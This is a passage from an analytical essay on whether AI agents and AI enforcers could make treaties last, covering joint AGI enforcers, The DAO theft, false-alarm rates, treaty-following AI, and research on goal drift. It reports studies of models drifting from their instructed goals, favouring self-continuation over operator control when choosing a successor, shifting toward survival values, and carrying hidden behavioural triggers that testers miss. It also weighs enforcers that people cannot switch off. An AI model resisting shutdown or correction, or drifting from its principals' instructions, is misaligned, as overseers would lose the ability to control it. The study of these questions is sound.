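2. They give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run both countries outright. Alternatively, the countries could build all their military and police systems to obey the treaty, to stop others from violating it, and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. These systems would also watch for anyone building forces that are not loyal to the treaty.
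3. They store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
4. The enforcing systems will change as they learn, so the parties reload the original AGI from time to time to check that its successors still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

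For a treaty, MacAskill's verification condition applies to all military and law-enforcement AIs and robots on both sides, and no current inspection method could meet it.

"All" is probably stricter than necessary. A few disloyal drones would lose to two loyal armies, so in most cases the treaty needs only enough loyal systems to defeat the rest. The exception is when a small force has weapons that can do decisive damage, such as nuclear missiles. The condition is also too weak in one way, because it covers only machines. A country that still had a large human army could use that army to break the treaty. The recipe works only once machines do most of the fighting or can overpower the people who do.

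### Building the enforcer together

If one side trained the enforcer alone, the other would suspect it of being secretly loyal to that side, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals design it jointly, as a compromise. They argue that an AGI could preserve a mind rather than only a text, and that this mind could give mostly unambiguous judgments about situations its designers never imagined. The parties could give the enforcer a definite aim, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, or have it do whatever some chosen group of people would have wanted.

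Dai's older idea of a merger goes further, because the original agents hand everything to a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. The usual way to mix two goals is to take a weighted sum. If agent A scores an outcome *U*<sub>A</sub> and agent B scores it *U*<sub>B</sub>, the successor maximises *w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>, where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the agents settle by bargaining.

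How well this works depends on what the agents want. Suppose they are dividing a stock of resources. If each agent's score is the logarithm of its share, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, the successor gives A exactly the fraction *w* and B the rest. But if both agents value every unit equally, the successor gives everything to the side with the larger weight, so moving *w* from 0.49 to 0.51 would transfer the entire stock from B to A. No agent that expected to have the smaller weight would sign that treaty.

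The agents might prefer to toss a coin for the whole stock, but a successor that follows standard decision theory has no reason to abide by the result. It values the toss at the average value of the two results, so it can't value the toss above both. If it ranks A's result higher, it will skip the toss and choose that result. If it ranks them equally, it has no reason to respect the toss afterwards. The agents need a successor that honours the toss because they agreed to it, and a formula that ranks only final results can't express that. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, concluded more generally that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

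The handover is dangerous too, since each agent would like the other to go first. They can remove most of this danger by designing the successor to carry out the compromise only if both hand over their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have. An agent that goes first then loses little if the other cheats, because its resources still serve its own goals. But the successor must be able to tell whether the handover is complete, and an agent that hands over 95% of its resources and hides the rest might fool it.

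### Treaty or ruler?

These arrangements demand very different sacrifices.

| Arrangement | What each party gives up | What each party keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Forces loyal to the treaty in both countries | The power to use its own army and police against the treaty | Its government, its territory and control of whatever the treaty leaves out |
| A jointly built enforcer with its own forces | The power to resist the enforcer as well | The same, for as long as the enforcer keeps to the treaty |
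| A merger | Its resources and its separate existence | A weight in the successor's goals |

An enforcer would add little to the parties' promises unless it was too strong for either of them to defeat. But an enforcer that strong would be their ruler, at least on the subjects the treaty covers, and a treaty is by definition an agreement between parties with no ruler over them.

It would also be hard to confine the enforcer to those subjects. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution might have to watch everyone else closely to stay dominant, so that it could prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach. An enforcer with a narrower job would face a similar problem. Even if the treaty covered only fishing quotas, a party could escape it by secretly raising an army large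 enough to overthrow the enforcer, so the enforcer would have to monitor military activity as well as fishing.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that AIs that have merged their goals would not even need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

Of the three arrangements, forces that stay in their own countries but refuse to break the treaty are the closest to an ordinary treaty, though an AGI would still have final authority over every dispute. The other two are better described as ways of founding a joint government. Much of the promised durability would come from ending the condition that makes treaties fragile. That might be an excellent trade, but the result should then be compared with human constitutions, and a jointly built AI would escape their usual fate only if no faction could capture it.

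### The theft from The DAO

Nobody has built an enforcing AI, but people have made agreements that computers carry out exactly. The best-known failure of such an agreement happened on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independently owned computers keep identical copies of. Users can put small programs called smart contracts on the ledger to hold money and pay it out by rule. The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund made of these contracts. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, as Morris (2016) reported in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*. According to its website, no explanation or other document could add to or change the obligations in the code.

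On 17 June 2016 someone began to drain the fund. Members could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved their share into a new "child" fund. The attacker's program called the function again before the first call had finished, so it collected the same share many times in one transaction. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, explained the method that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares the fund to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the customer's balance.

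The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million. This was around a third of the fund and about 5% of all ether in existence. The price of ether fell from over $21 to about $13. Ethereum's computers had run the code exactly as written. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether was therefore rightfully theirs and that taking it back would be a seizure. The terms on The DAO's website gave this argument some support.

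Buterin's first post described a proposed software change that would freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transactions. In July the community went further. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a 15 July post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. A community vote would determine the default setting in Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum.

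On 20 July, the change moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. This was much more than the thief had taken, because it included ether that friendly hackers had moved out of the fund to protect it. Buterin called the transfer an "irregular state change" in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) and reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, were working on the altered version.

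A minority rejected the altered ledger. *The Ethereum Classic Declaration Of Independence* defended a ledger free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference", and its supporters kept running the original, which left the theft in place. On 26 July, Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation would put its resources behind the altered ledger. According to Sirer, the original is now worth far less than 1% as much as the altered one.

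### Exact is not the same as faithful

The DAO's code ran exactly as written and paid out the same share many times over, which its programmers hadn't intended. An AGI enforcing an agreement ought to do better, because it would understand the agreement's purpose as well as its text. Any competent judge would see that a fund isn't meant to pay the same share repeatedly.

But an enforcer that may follow a treaty's purpose over its text has discretion, so the parties cannot predict from the text alone what it will do. They may well prefer sensible enforcement to literal enforcement, but allowing it means giving up the claim that AI would apply a treaty's terms exactly. It also reopens the question of who decides what the treaty means.

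The enforcer's goal could also contain mistakes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure other countries if it had AI capable enough to overpower them. One option is to write respect for their sovereignty into the specification for how American AI models should behave, but the paper warns that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the specified behaviour.

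Such a failure might be harder to spot than The DAO's was. One of Sirer's colleagues had warned about this type of flaw in August 2014, and in May 2016 Sirer and two others publicly urged people not to use the fund. They could do this because they could read the code, whereas nobody can yet read a large network's weights in the same way. Sirer reports that audits became standard practice after the theft, and that researchers began using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proof covers only the requirements someone thought to specify. Sirer also expects AI systems to find flaws faster than people can fix them.

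### Who runs the machines?

The original result stood for 33 days, until most of the people running the computers wanted a different one. Sirer concludes that technology depends on code and not on social consensus. I draw almost the opposite conclusion, because a consensus among developers, miners and users overrode the code on who owned the ether.

In a treaty between two powers, the parties would probably run the machines that enforce it. If both wanted a different outcome, changing the program would be ordinary renegotiation, and nobody could object. But Ethereum's majority overruled an attacker who had not consented, along with a minority who objected on principle. In a treaty with many members, a coalition that ran most of the enforcing machines could do the same to a member that had kept to every term. Ethereum's dissenters could at least keep their own copy of the ledger, an option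 that two powers disputing ownership of an island would not have.

Even so, reversing one theft took almost five weeks and the support of most miners, and it permanently split the network. Few treaties between states are that hard to override. Spreading a treaty's enforcing machines among many countries could make it even harder to override, though a great power might still seize the machines within its reach.

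The fund's slowness also saved its investors. Before the theft, Sirer had worried that members could withdraw their money only after several waiting periods and votes. Those rules kept the attacker from cashing out for at least 27 days, which gave the community time to act. An enforcer that acted instantly would leave no such time. On the day of the theft, Buterin advised against putting more than about $10 million into any one contract unless people could easily agree to reverse a mistake. A treaty between great powers would have far more than that at stake.

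### Automatic retaliation and false alarms

The parties could try to rule out second thoughts by making punishment automatic. Leskelä explains that outsiders may be unable to read an intelligent agent's intentions, but they can understand a simple device that responds to certain events in a fixed way. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. But Soviet leaders told outsiders little about it, which wasted much of its power to deter. Leskelä adds that such devices are much better suited to threatening destruction than to enforcing the complicated terms of a trade agreement.

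In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered its satellites. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. A device that exactly enforced the rule "retaliate if the sensors report an attack" would have started a nuclear war.

A lasting treaty needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose the enforcer checks for violations once a day, one check in 100,000 wrongly reports a violation, and the automatic response destroys the treaty. False alarms alone then create a hazard rate of about 0.37% a year, which gives the treaty a half-life of about 190 years. This hazard rate is higher than the 0.25% a year for the multilateral treaties of the late 1940s. For a half-life of a million years, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about one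 in 530 million checks.

Deterring real violations means that a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. If a party cheats only once in 1,000 years, nearly four in five of the alarms in this example are false. An enforcer with good judgment would therefore investigate before punishing anyone, as Petrov in effect did. It could also start with small, reversible penalties.

Waiting a month is sensible in a dispute over money, but it could be fatal if the violation is a surprise attack. A rival might also learn to fool the sensors, to hide an attack or to provoke undeserved punishment of the other side. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that researchers have done little public work on making AI that detects military aggression robust against such deception.

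### Do the parties have to be AIs?

Nothing in MacAskill's four steps requires the parties to be AI agents. States could get some of the benefit with much less. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that each state should bind only its own agents. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for treaty provisions that the action might breach.
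2. It works through the plausible interpretations of those provisions.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

These agents would restrain only their own side, so there would be no ruler above the parties and the agreement would still be a treaty. The state would keep its army and government, and lose only the ability to have its AI agents break the agreement.

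That loss matters more as agents take over work from officials and soldiers. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. An agent that was loyal to its government but indifferent to law would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. They add that such an agent might break a treaty without any order because it judged that this would benefit its government. Other states would probably assume the worst. So states that adopt such agents may keep their treaties less faithfully than states do now.

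The restraint would not be exact either. Suppose the treaty lets an agent take any action with less than a 1% chance of being a breach. An agent that took 10,000 actions just under that limit would commit about 100 breaches. A large team of agents could also carry out a forbidden operation in pieces, with each agent concluding that its piece was lawful. And a state could send forbidden work to agents in a government department that the treaty did not cover.

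Legal skill is probably not the main obstacle. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The arguments earned average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. It is harder to know whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones. In another experiment, models correctly described how lawyers establish customary international law, but then reached their answers by a general search that included unsuitable sources. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on a legal question and then decide to refuse.

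Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote in 2025 that AI agents were still too brittle for the job. Agents have improved a lot since then, but their reasons are still hard to check.

If this proposal worked, states could also have treaties that machines enforce. Much of the supposed difference between AI agents and states would then just reflect the difference between machine-enforced treaties and unenforced ones.

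### Who can switch it off?

The best reply is that a government could still escape a treaty without persuading its agents to break it. It could replace them with agents that weren't constrained to follow the treaty, or it could lawfully withdraw, leaving the agents no treaty to follow. Treaty-following agents would have kept Russia and the United States within New START's limits only until the treaty expired.

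*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could make "nearly irrevocable" commitments to share the benefits of AI, but it leaves open when a treaty should allow withdrawal. It also doesn't settle how to ensure that new models follow the treaty. A treaty could require today's agents to make sure their successors follow it, but most states would probably refuse to give agents the access and authority they would need, and a misaligned agent with such powers would be dangerous.

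Governments have reasons not to replace the agents bound by a treaty. Replacing every agent in an army takes time, and if the other side can inspect those agents, it will have a chance to respond before the breach. But advance warning doesn't force a government to keep the treaty. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Moorhouse's proposal, objected that powerful parties have often gone back on earlier deals, and asked what would make them honour these ones once the feared imbalance of power had arrived.

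States would be right to hesitate over the obvious solution, an enforcer that people can't switch off, because an AI that resists its own shutdown is one of the main things that AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* notes a related conflict between safety and commitment. An AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works could hardly merge with one that does not, because the people in charge could undo the merger. A government that can bind itself permanently also gives its rivals a reason to pressure it into doing so, which is why *Demonstrating Restraint* recommends developing ways to commit only to reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

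The reply is weaker as an argument that AI agents would do better than states. An AI agent that controlled its own hardware could dismantle an enforcer just as a government could. The agent could give up that control, but a government could also give up its power to dismantle the enforcer. AI agents have an advantage only if they are less likely than governments to later want their freedom back, which depends on how stable their goals are.

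## Do AI agents escape changes of leadership and changes of goal?

A treaty partner can change because someone new takes charge, or because the same party comes to want something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought report that AI agents could avoid both. Software doesn't age, and an agent with copies in many distant places is unlikely to be lost to an accident or assassination. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy every copy.

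Natural catastrophes are probably a minor threat. Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity's half-life from this cause alone would be nearly 700,000 years. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills crops. AI agents should do better than humans because they could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

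### Copies that outvote errors

Stored data can decay, since disks fail and stray radiation flips bits. The simplest way to correct errors is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption each year, and every December the agent repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority.

| Copies | Chance that most are corrupt in a given year | Half-life of the data |
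|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 69 years |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | about 2,300 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 70,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million | about 2 million years |

Seven unreliable copies are therefore enough to last more than a million years, and engineers have codes that use far less storage. An agent can protect a calculation in the same way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Making a trillion-step calculation a million times longer raises the number of machines needed for each part by only about half.

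The table assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it at once, which is why Finnveden and colleagues want the copies to be far apart. But distance does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share, or against an argument that would persuade every copy that hears it. If the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 a year, the half-life is about 690 years, however many copies the agent keeps.

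Varying the copies helps only if their errors differ too. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had language models play people with set values in a series of conversations. The share of characters whose values changed much was small, from 1.9% with GPT-4o to 6.4% with a small Gemma model. But with every model the shift was towards putting survival and security first, so a vote among these models would have confirmed it.

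### Keeping the data without keeping the goal

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written. It can't prevent changes that come from running the program correctly, such as the changes a program is designed to undergo as it learns.

Human values are spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can change what a person wants as well as what they know. Today's AI agents seem similar. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that companies train models once to behave well and again to reason and pursue long tasks, but that the training for skill also affects values. An agent's goals also depend partly on its instructions and surroundings. If an agent instead kept its goal in a separate file that learning never changed, copying the file would be enough to preserve the goal.

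Even a goal in a separate file has to refer to things in the world, and the agent's understanding of those things can change. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's picture of the world changes so much that the concepts in its goal no longer match anything in that picture. Suppose two powers agree to run no more than 1,000 AI agents each, and build a monitor whose goal is to uphold that limit. At first every agent is one program on one machine, so counting is easy. Decades later, one power's AI is a single computation that splits into 40,000 streams of thought and merges again many times a second. The monitor could count one agent or 40,000. Its goal has not changed, but two perfect copies of the monitor might reach opposite conclusions about whether anyone has broken the treaty.

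### What the remedies cost

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to limit drift besides consulting a stored original. The simplest is to reset agents often to an earlier, well-tested state. An agent reset to the same state every month can't drift for longer than that, but it also can't gain more than a month's experience of its treaty partner. It could leave notes for its next self, but the notes could carry the drift.

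For work that needs long experience, less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. The supervisor won't always understand why the experienced agent wants to do something. If it vetoes whatever it doesn't understand, it loses much of the benefit of experience. If it vetoes only obvious disasters, which is closer to the proposal, it can miss slow changes.

Agents could also test one another repeatedly in simulated crises. This takes a lot of computing power, and a tester might fall for the same argument that changed the agent under test, though hopefully a few testers would remain unaffected and raise the alarm. Testers also cannot stage every trigger. For example, an agent might change its behavior only when shown the factors of a certain enormous number, which it could check by multiplying but a tester might be unable to find.

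A very cautious institution might keep its agents away from any argument that seems to unsettle them. It could even halt philosophy and then technology, so that its agents never met a situation their designers had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to use such methods could practically eliminate drift from within. But they assume an institution with no serious rival, which can be slow and wasteful without being overtaken. If one of two treaty partners reset its agents every month and stopped its research while the other did neither, the first would soon be weaker. Both would have to accept the same handicaps, and each would need to check that the other had done so.

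### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured goal drift in language-model agents since 2025, mostly over hours of simulated work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news stories and emails to push it towards the opposite goal, without ordering it to switch. A drift score of 0 meant that the agent invested as it would have without pressure, and 1 meant complete drift.

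When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

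Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the agents' past actions. Replacing the record with filler of the same length caused little drift, so the agents were not drifting simply because the instruction was far back in the text. Filling it with nonsense replies caused more drift, which suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

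Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. It received the correct instructions and a long record of the earlier agent ignoring them. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without step-by-step reasoning continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

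In the hardest version of this test, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. Most of the other models spent new money correctly but failed to sell what their predecessor had bought, much as a government might stop building banned weapons but keep its old ones. But the effect depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues had agents rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well from a bad predecessor.

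An agent can also stick to a goal out of habit when it is supposed to drop it. When the researchers rewrote the instructions partway through, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. This kind of persistence would be a poor basis for a treaty, since the same habit would make an agent continue a violation.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested three models as coding agents on 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs for each setting. In one setting, the instructions told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep it. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted from them.

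Many people would be glad that GPT-5 mini insisted on the security check. In a treaty, though, agents may drift first from the terms that conflict with their trained values, and a rival able to put text in front of an agent could speed this up. Arike and colleagues likewise found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty than when they bluntly demanded a change. Finnveden and colleagues list social pressure among the things that change human goals and hope that designers could remove it from AI, but these models are still susceptible to it.

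An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any outside pressure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write itself lessons about what had worked. When it could consult those lessons, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. In another test, models that read customer service records in which refunds had earned good ratings offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. A treaty agent might similarly learn from its own records that small violations bring good results.

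*SEABench* (2026) criticises this study for covering short periods and using tests that were not designed for agents that change over time. The objection applies to most of this research. *ContextEcho* (2026) goes further than most by testing 23 models on a coding session of 9,643 steps, but even that is very short compared with a treaty meant to last for centuries.

Drift can also be hard to see in an agent's records. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents that have lost their goal from agents that still have it in front of them but no longer connect it with what it refers to. An inspector who found a treaty's full text in an agent's memory could easily miss the second problem.

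### Replacement by a newer model

An AI model can last forever, but its owners may not want to keep using it. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and one on the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. At one new model every four months, an agent would change models 12 times during one American presidential term, faster than any stable government turns over. Two powers could agree to keep a particular model in charge of their treaty, but within a few years that model would be dealing with far more capable systems.

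A treaty legally binds the state, so each new government inherits it. AI agents would need a similar rule about what counts as the same agent. Any update ends a signatory defined as a set of weights, but one defined as whatever system pursues a certain goal can survive any number of new models.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows that what an AI model identifies as itself affects its choices. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, which might be the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. When the researchers then proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to an identical copy, models trained to identify with their goal approved 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models and 11% for models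 trained to identify with their running process.

An agent that cares about its goal has a reason to influence its successor, because it judges the future by its current goal and a successor with a different goal would probably do less to achieve it. An agent committed to a treaty would therefore try to build successors that are also committed to it, which seems ideal in a treaty partner.

Hao and Ho also tested this tendency. They told each model to imagine that it had developed a more capable successor and would soon retire. Untrained models chose to have the successor follow the human operator 96% of the time and to make it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation 43% to 48% of the time. These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. They suggest that a model could acquire a motive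 to preserve itself without anyone intending it, but not that it could act on that motive.

To bind a successor, an agent would need a say in the successor's training, a reliable way to pass on its goal, and a way to check a mind more capable than its own. Companies now decide how AI systems are trained, and there is no reliable way yet to pass on a goal. For checking, Finnveden and colleagues suggest increasing capability in small steps, with many older systems examining each slightly stronger one.

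Small steps mean more handovers, and failed handovers add up just as missed updates do. If an agent hands over to a successor three times a year and each handover has a 99% chance of preserving its commitment, the commitment has a half-life of only 23 years. It would match the late-1940s treaties' rate of 0.25% a year only if no more than about 1 handover in 1,200 failed. Still, an agent's successor might be designed to keep the commitment, as no president's successor can be. Forethought's MacAskill points out that people have never been able to determine the next generation's values precisely, whereas designers might one day choose an AI's preferences.

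AI developers have good reason not to let agents make that choice, since an agent trying to preserve its goal would resist attempts to correct mistakes in that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify a goal so that the agent has no incentive to protect it from updates its developers send through an approved channel. An agent built this way might be safer, but it would keep a treaty only as long as the people controlling the channel wanted it to, so an election or coup could again end the treaty. The parties could require both sides to approve every update, but then neither could quickly fix a dangerous mistake in its own agent.

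### How much would abolishing death gain?

Data on human rulers give a rough idea of how much instability comes from ageing. In the interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described using databases of political leaders to model how age affects a dictator's chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing from the model, the average dictator's time in power rose only from about 12 years to about 16. If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, ageing would account for about a quarter of it.

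Ageing matters so little because, by Sandberg's account, relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and the ambitious people around them bring most of them down. In 2023, Finnveden and colleagues cited the estimate as forthcoming. No published version seems to have appeared since, so outsiders can't check the data or the method.

An average gain of four years could also include a few very large ones. If abolishing ageing did nothing for 98% of dictators but gave the other 2% 200 more years each, the average gain would still be four years. A treaty meant to last for centuries depends on those rare cases. Estimates based on past dictators may also understate the effect of ageing, because dictators are getting older. Nyrup reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.

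A ruler's death also changes less than one might expect. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime lasted through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a dictator left in any other way. Part of the gap is probably because rulers secure enough to die in office tend to have strong regimes. But a surviving regime can still change course. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues also cite, considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

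For an AI agent, the larger gain might come from no longer depending on other people. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. This would protect him from being overthrown by colleagues, which is how most dictators fall, whereas an end to ageing would not. It would work only if the copies cared about the same things, and copies of a person who mainly wanted power for himself might fight over it.

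Copies that share a goal have little reason to plot against each other, but one flaw or one persuasive argument could turn them all at once. An agent could instead staff its government with different kinds of AI, which might catch each other's mistakes, but some of them might try to replace it.

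## Who decides what a treaty means when the world has changed?

Even an agent whose goal never drifts has to apply old promises to things nobody foresaw. Suppose that in 2040 two AI agents, A and B, sign a treaty banning pulse weapons, which they define as devices that disable computers with a burst of electromagnetic energy. Fifty years later, B breeds a microbe that eats the plastic insulation on wiring. Releasing it in a data centre could ruin every machine there within a few weeks. B says it bred the microbe to recycle old electronics, but A says B has broken the treaty.

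### Why the words run out

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that people almost never manage to write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

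AI agents could foresee more cases than people can. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write much longer treaties for such agents, including rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. But no list can cover every case. If weapons differ in 30 yes-or-no features, there are over a billion kinds, and each additional feature doubles that number. The microbe differs in a way that A and B never thought to include. They could have used general words, such as "any weapon that disables computers", which cover an unlimited number of cases, but someone would then have to decide whether a recycling microbe is a weapon.

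A party may also leave a gap on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party who knows about a missing case may keep quiet, because raising it would reveal valuable information. B, for example, might already have been studying plastic-eating microbes in 2040.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the instructions people give to AI systems have the same kind of gaps. Their example is a robot that earns a reward only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because the worker knows that a court might award damages, that the employer would be angry, and that people shouldn't break each other's things.

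They conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult outside norms like these, and that building in one community's norms would not be enough. For example, perhaps the worker should break the vase if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

States have courts, customs and a shared body of law to fill the gaps in their treaties. Two AI agents would have to borrow these from people or create their own.

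### How courts read old treaties

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the main rules for interpreting treaties between states. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider what the parties have since agreed, how they have applied the treaty, and other international law that binds them. If the meaning is still unclear or leads to an absurd result, Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult the negotiating records.

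Under these rules, a court can sometimes give an old word a new meaning. In 1858, Nicaragua granted Costa Rica the right to navigate part of the San Juan river "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua later argued that this meant "with articles of trade", which would exclude boats carrying only tourists. The International Court of Justice (2009) agreed with Costa Rica that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", and ruled that "commerce" had its present meaning, which includes carrying passengers for money. The court reasoned that parties who use a general term in a treaty with no end date must normally expect its meaning to change.

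That reasoning would not help A much. "Commerce" is a general word, but nobody would ordinarily describe a microbe as a device that emits a burst of electromagnetic energy. A court would probably rule for B, even if the microbe defeated the treaty's purpose. If A and B had banned "pulse weapons and all analogous weapons", A would have a much better case.

In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) tested the effects of precise and general treaty wording on 450 people with legal training, mostly students and recent graduates of American law schools. They competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing advice on whether an imaginary treaty restricted a new satellite. When the satellite differed only slightly from earlier ones, a precise definition worked well. When it had a kind of orbit the drafters had not considered, participants given the precise definition tended to say the treaty did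 not restrict it, while those given more general wording tended to say it did.

Some participants advised the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it. They reached much the same conclusions as those advising a neutral regulator, but wrote more about protecting the government's credibility. This suggests, encouragingly, that even an interested party's lawyers can't make words mean whatever they like. But the contest rewarded persuasive essays, and a government that feared for its survival might be less scrupulous.

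Canfil finds a similar pattern in two real bans on chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol is only about 350 words long and bans poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". When American forces used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, most governments that took a position thought the protocol covered the gases. The United States eventually gave up most uses of tear gas in war and joined the protocol.

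The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is over 200 pages and includes lists of particular chemicals. The lists did not include novichok, a Soviet nerve agent that Russian operatives used in an attack in England in 2018. The Soviet Union had kept its novichok research secret during the negotiations, and the members did not update the lists until 2020.

The convention also has a general definition that covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and Britain and its allies did call the attack a violation. Canfil therefore goes too far in concluding that the gap prevented other states from accusing Russia of one. The omission mattered more for inspections, since the lists determine which chemicals states must declare. A and B should probably have used both methods, with a general ban to cover unforeseen cases and a precise list so that inspectors know what to look for.

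A party might instead argue that the world has changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if three conditions hold: the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a border, or to escape any treaty if its own breach caused the change.

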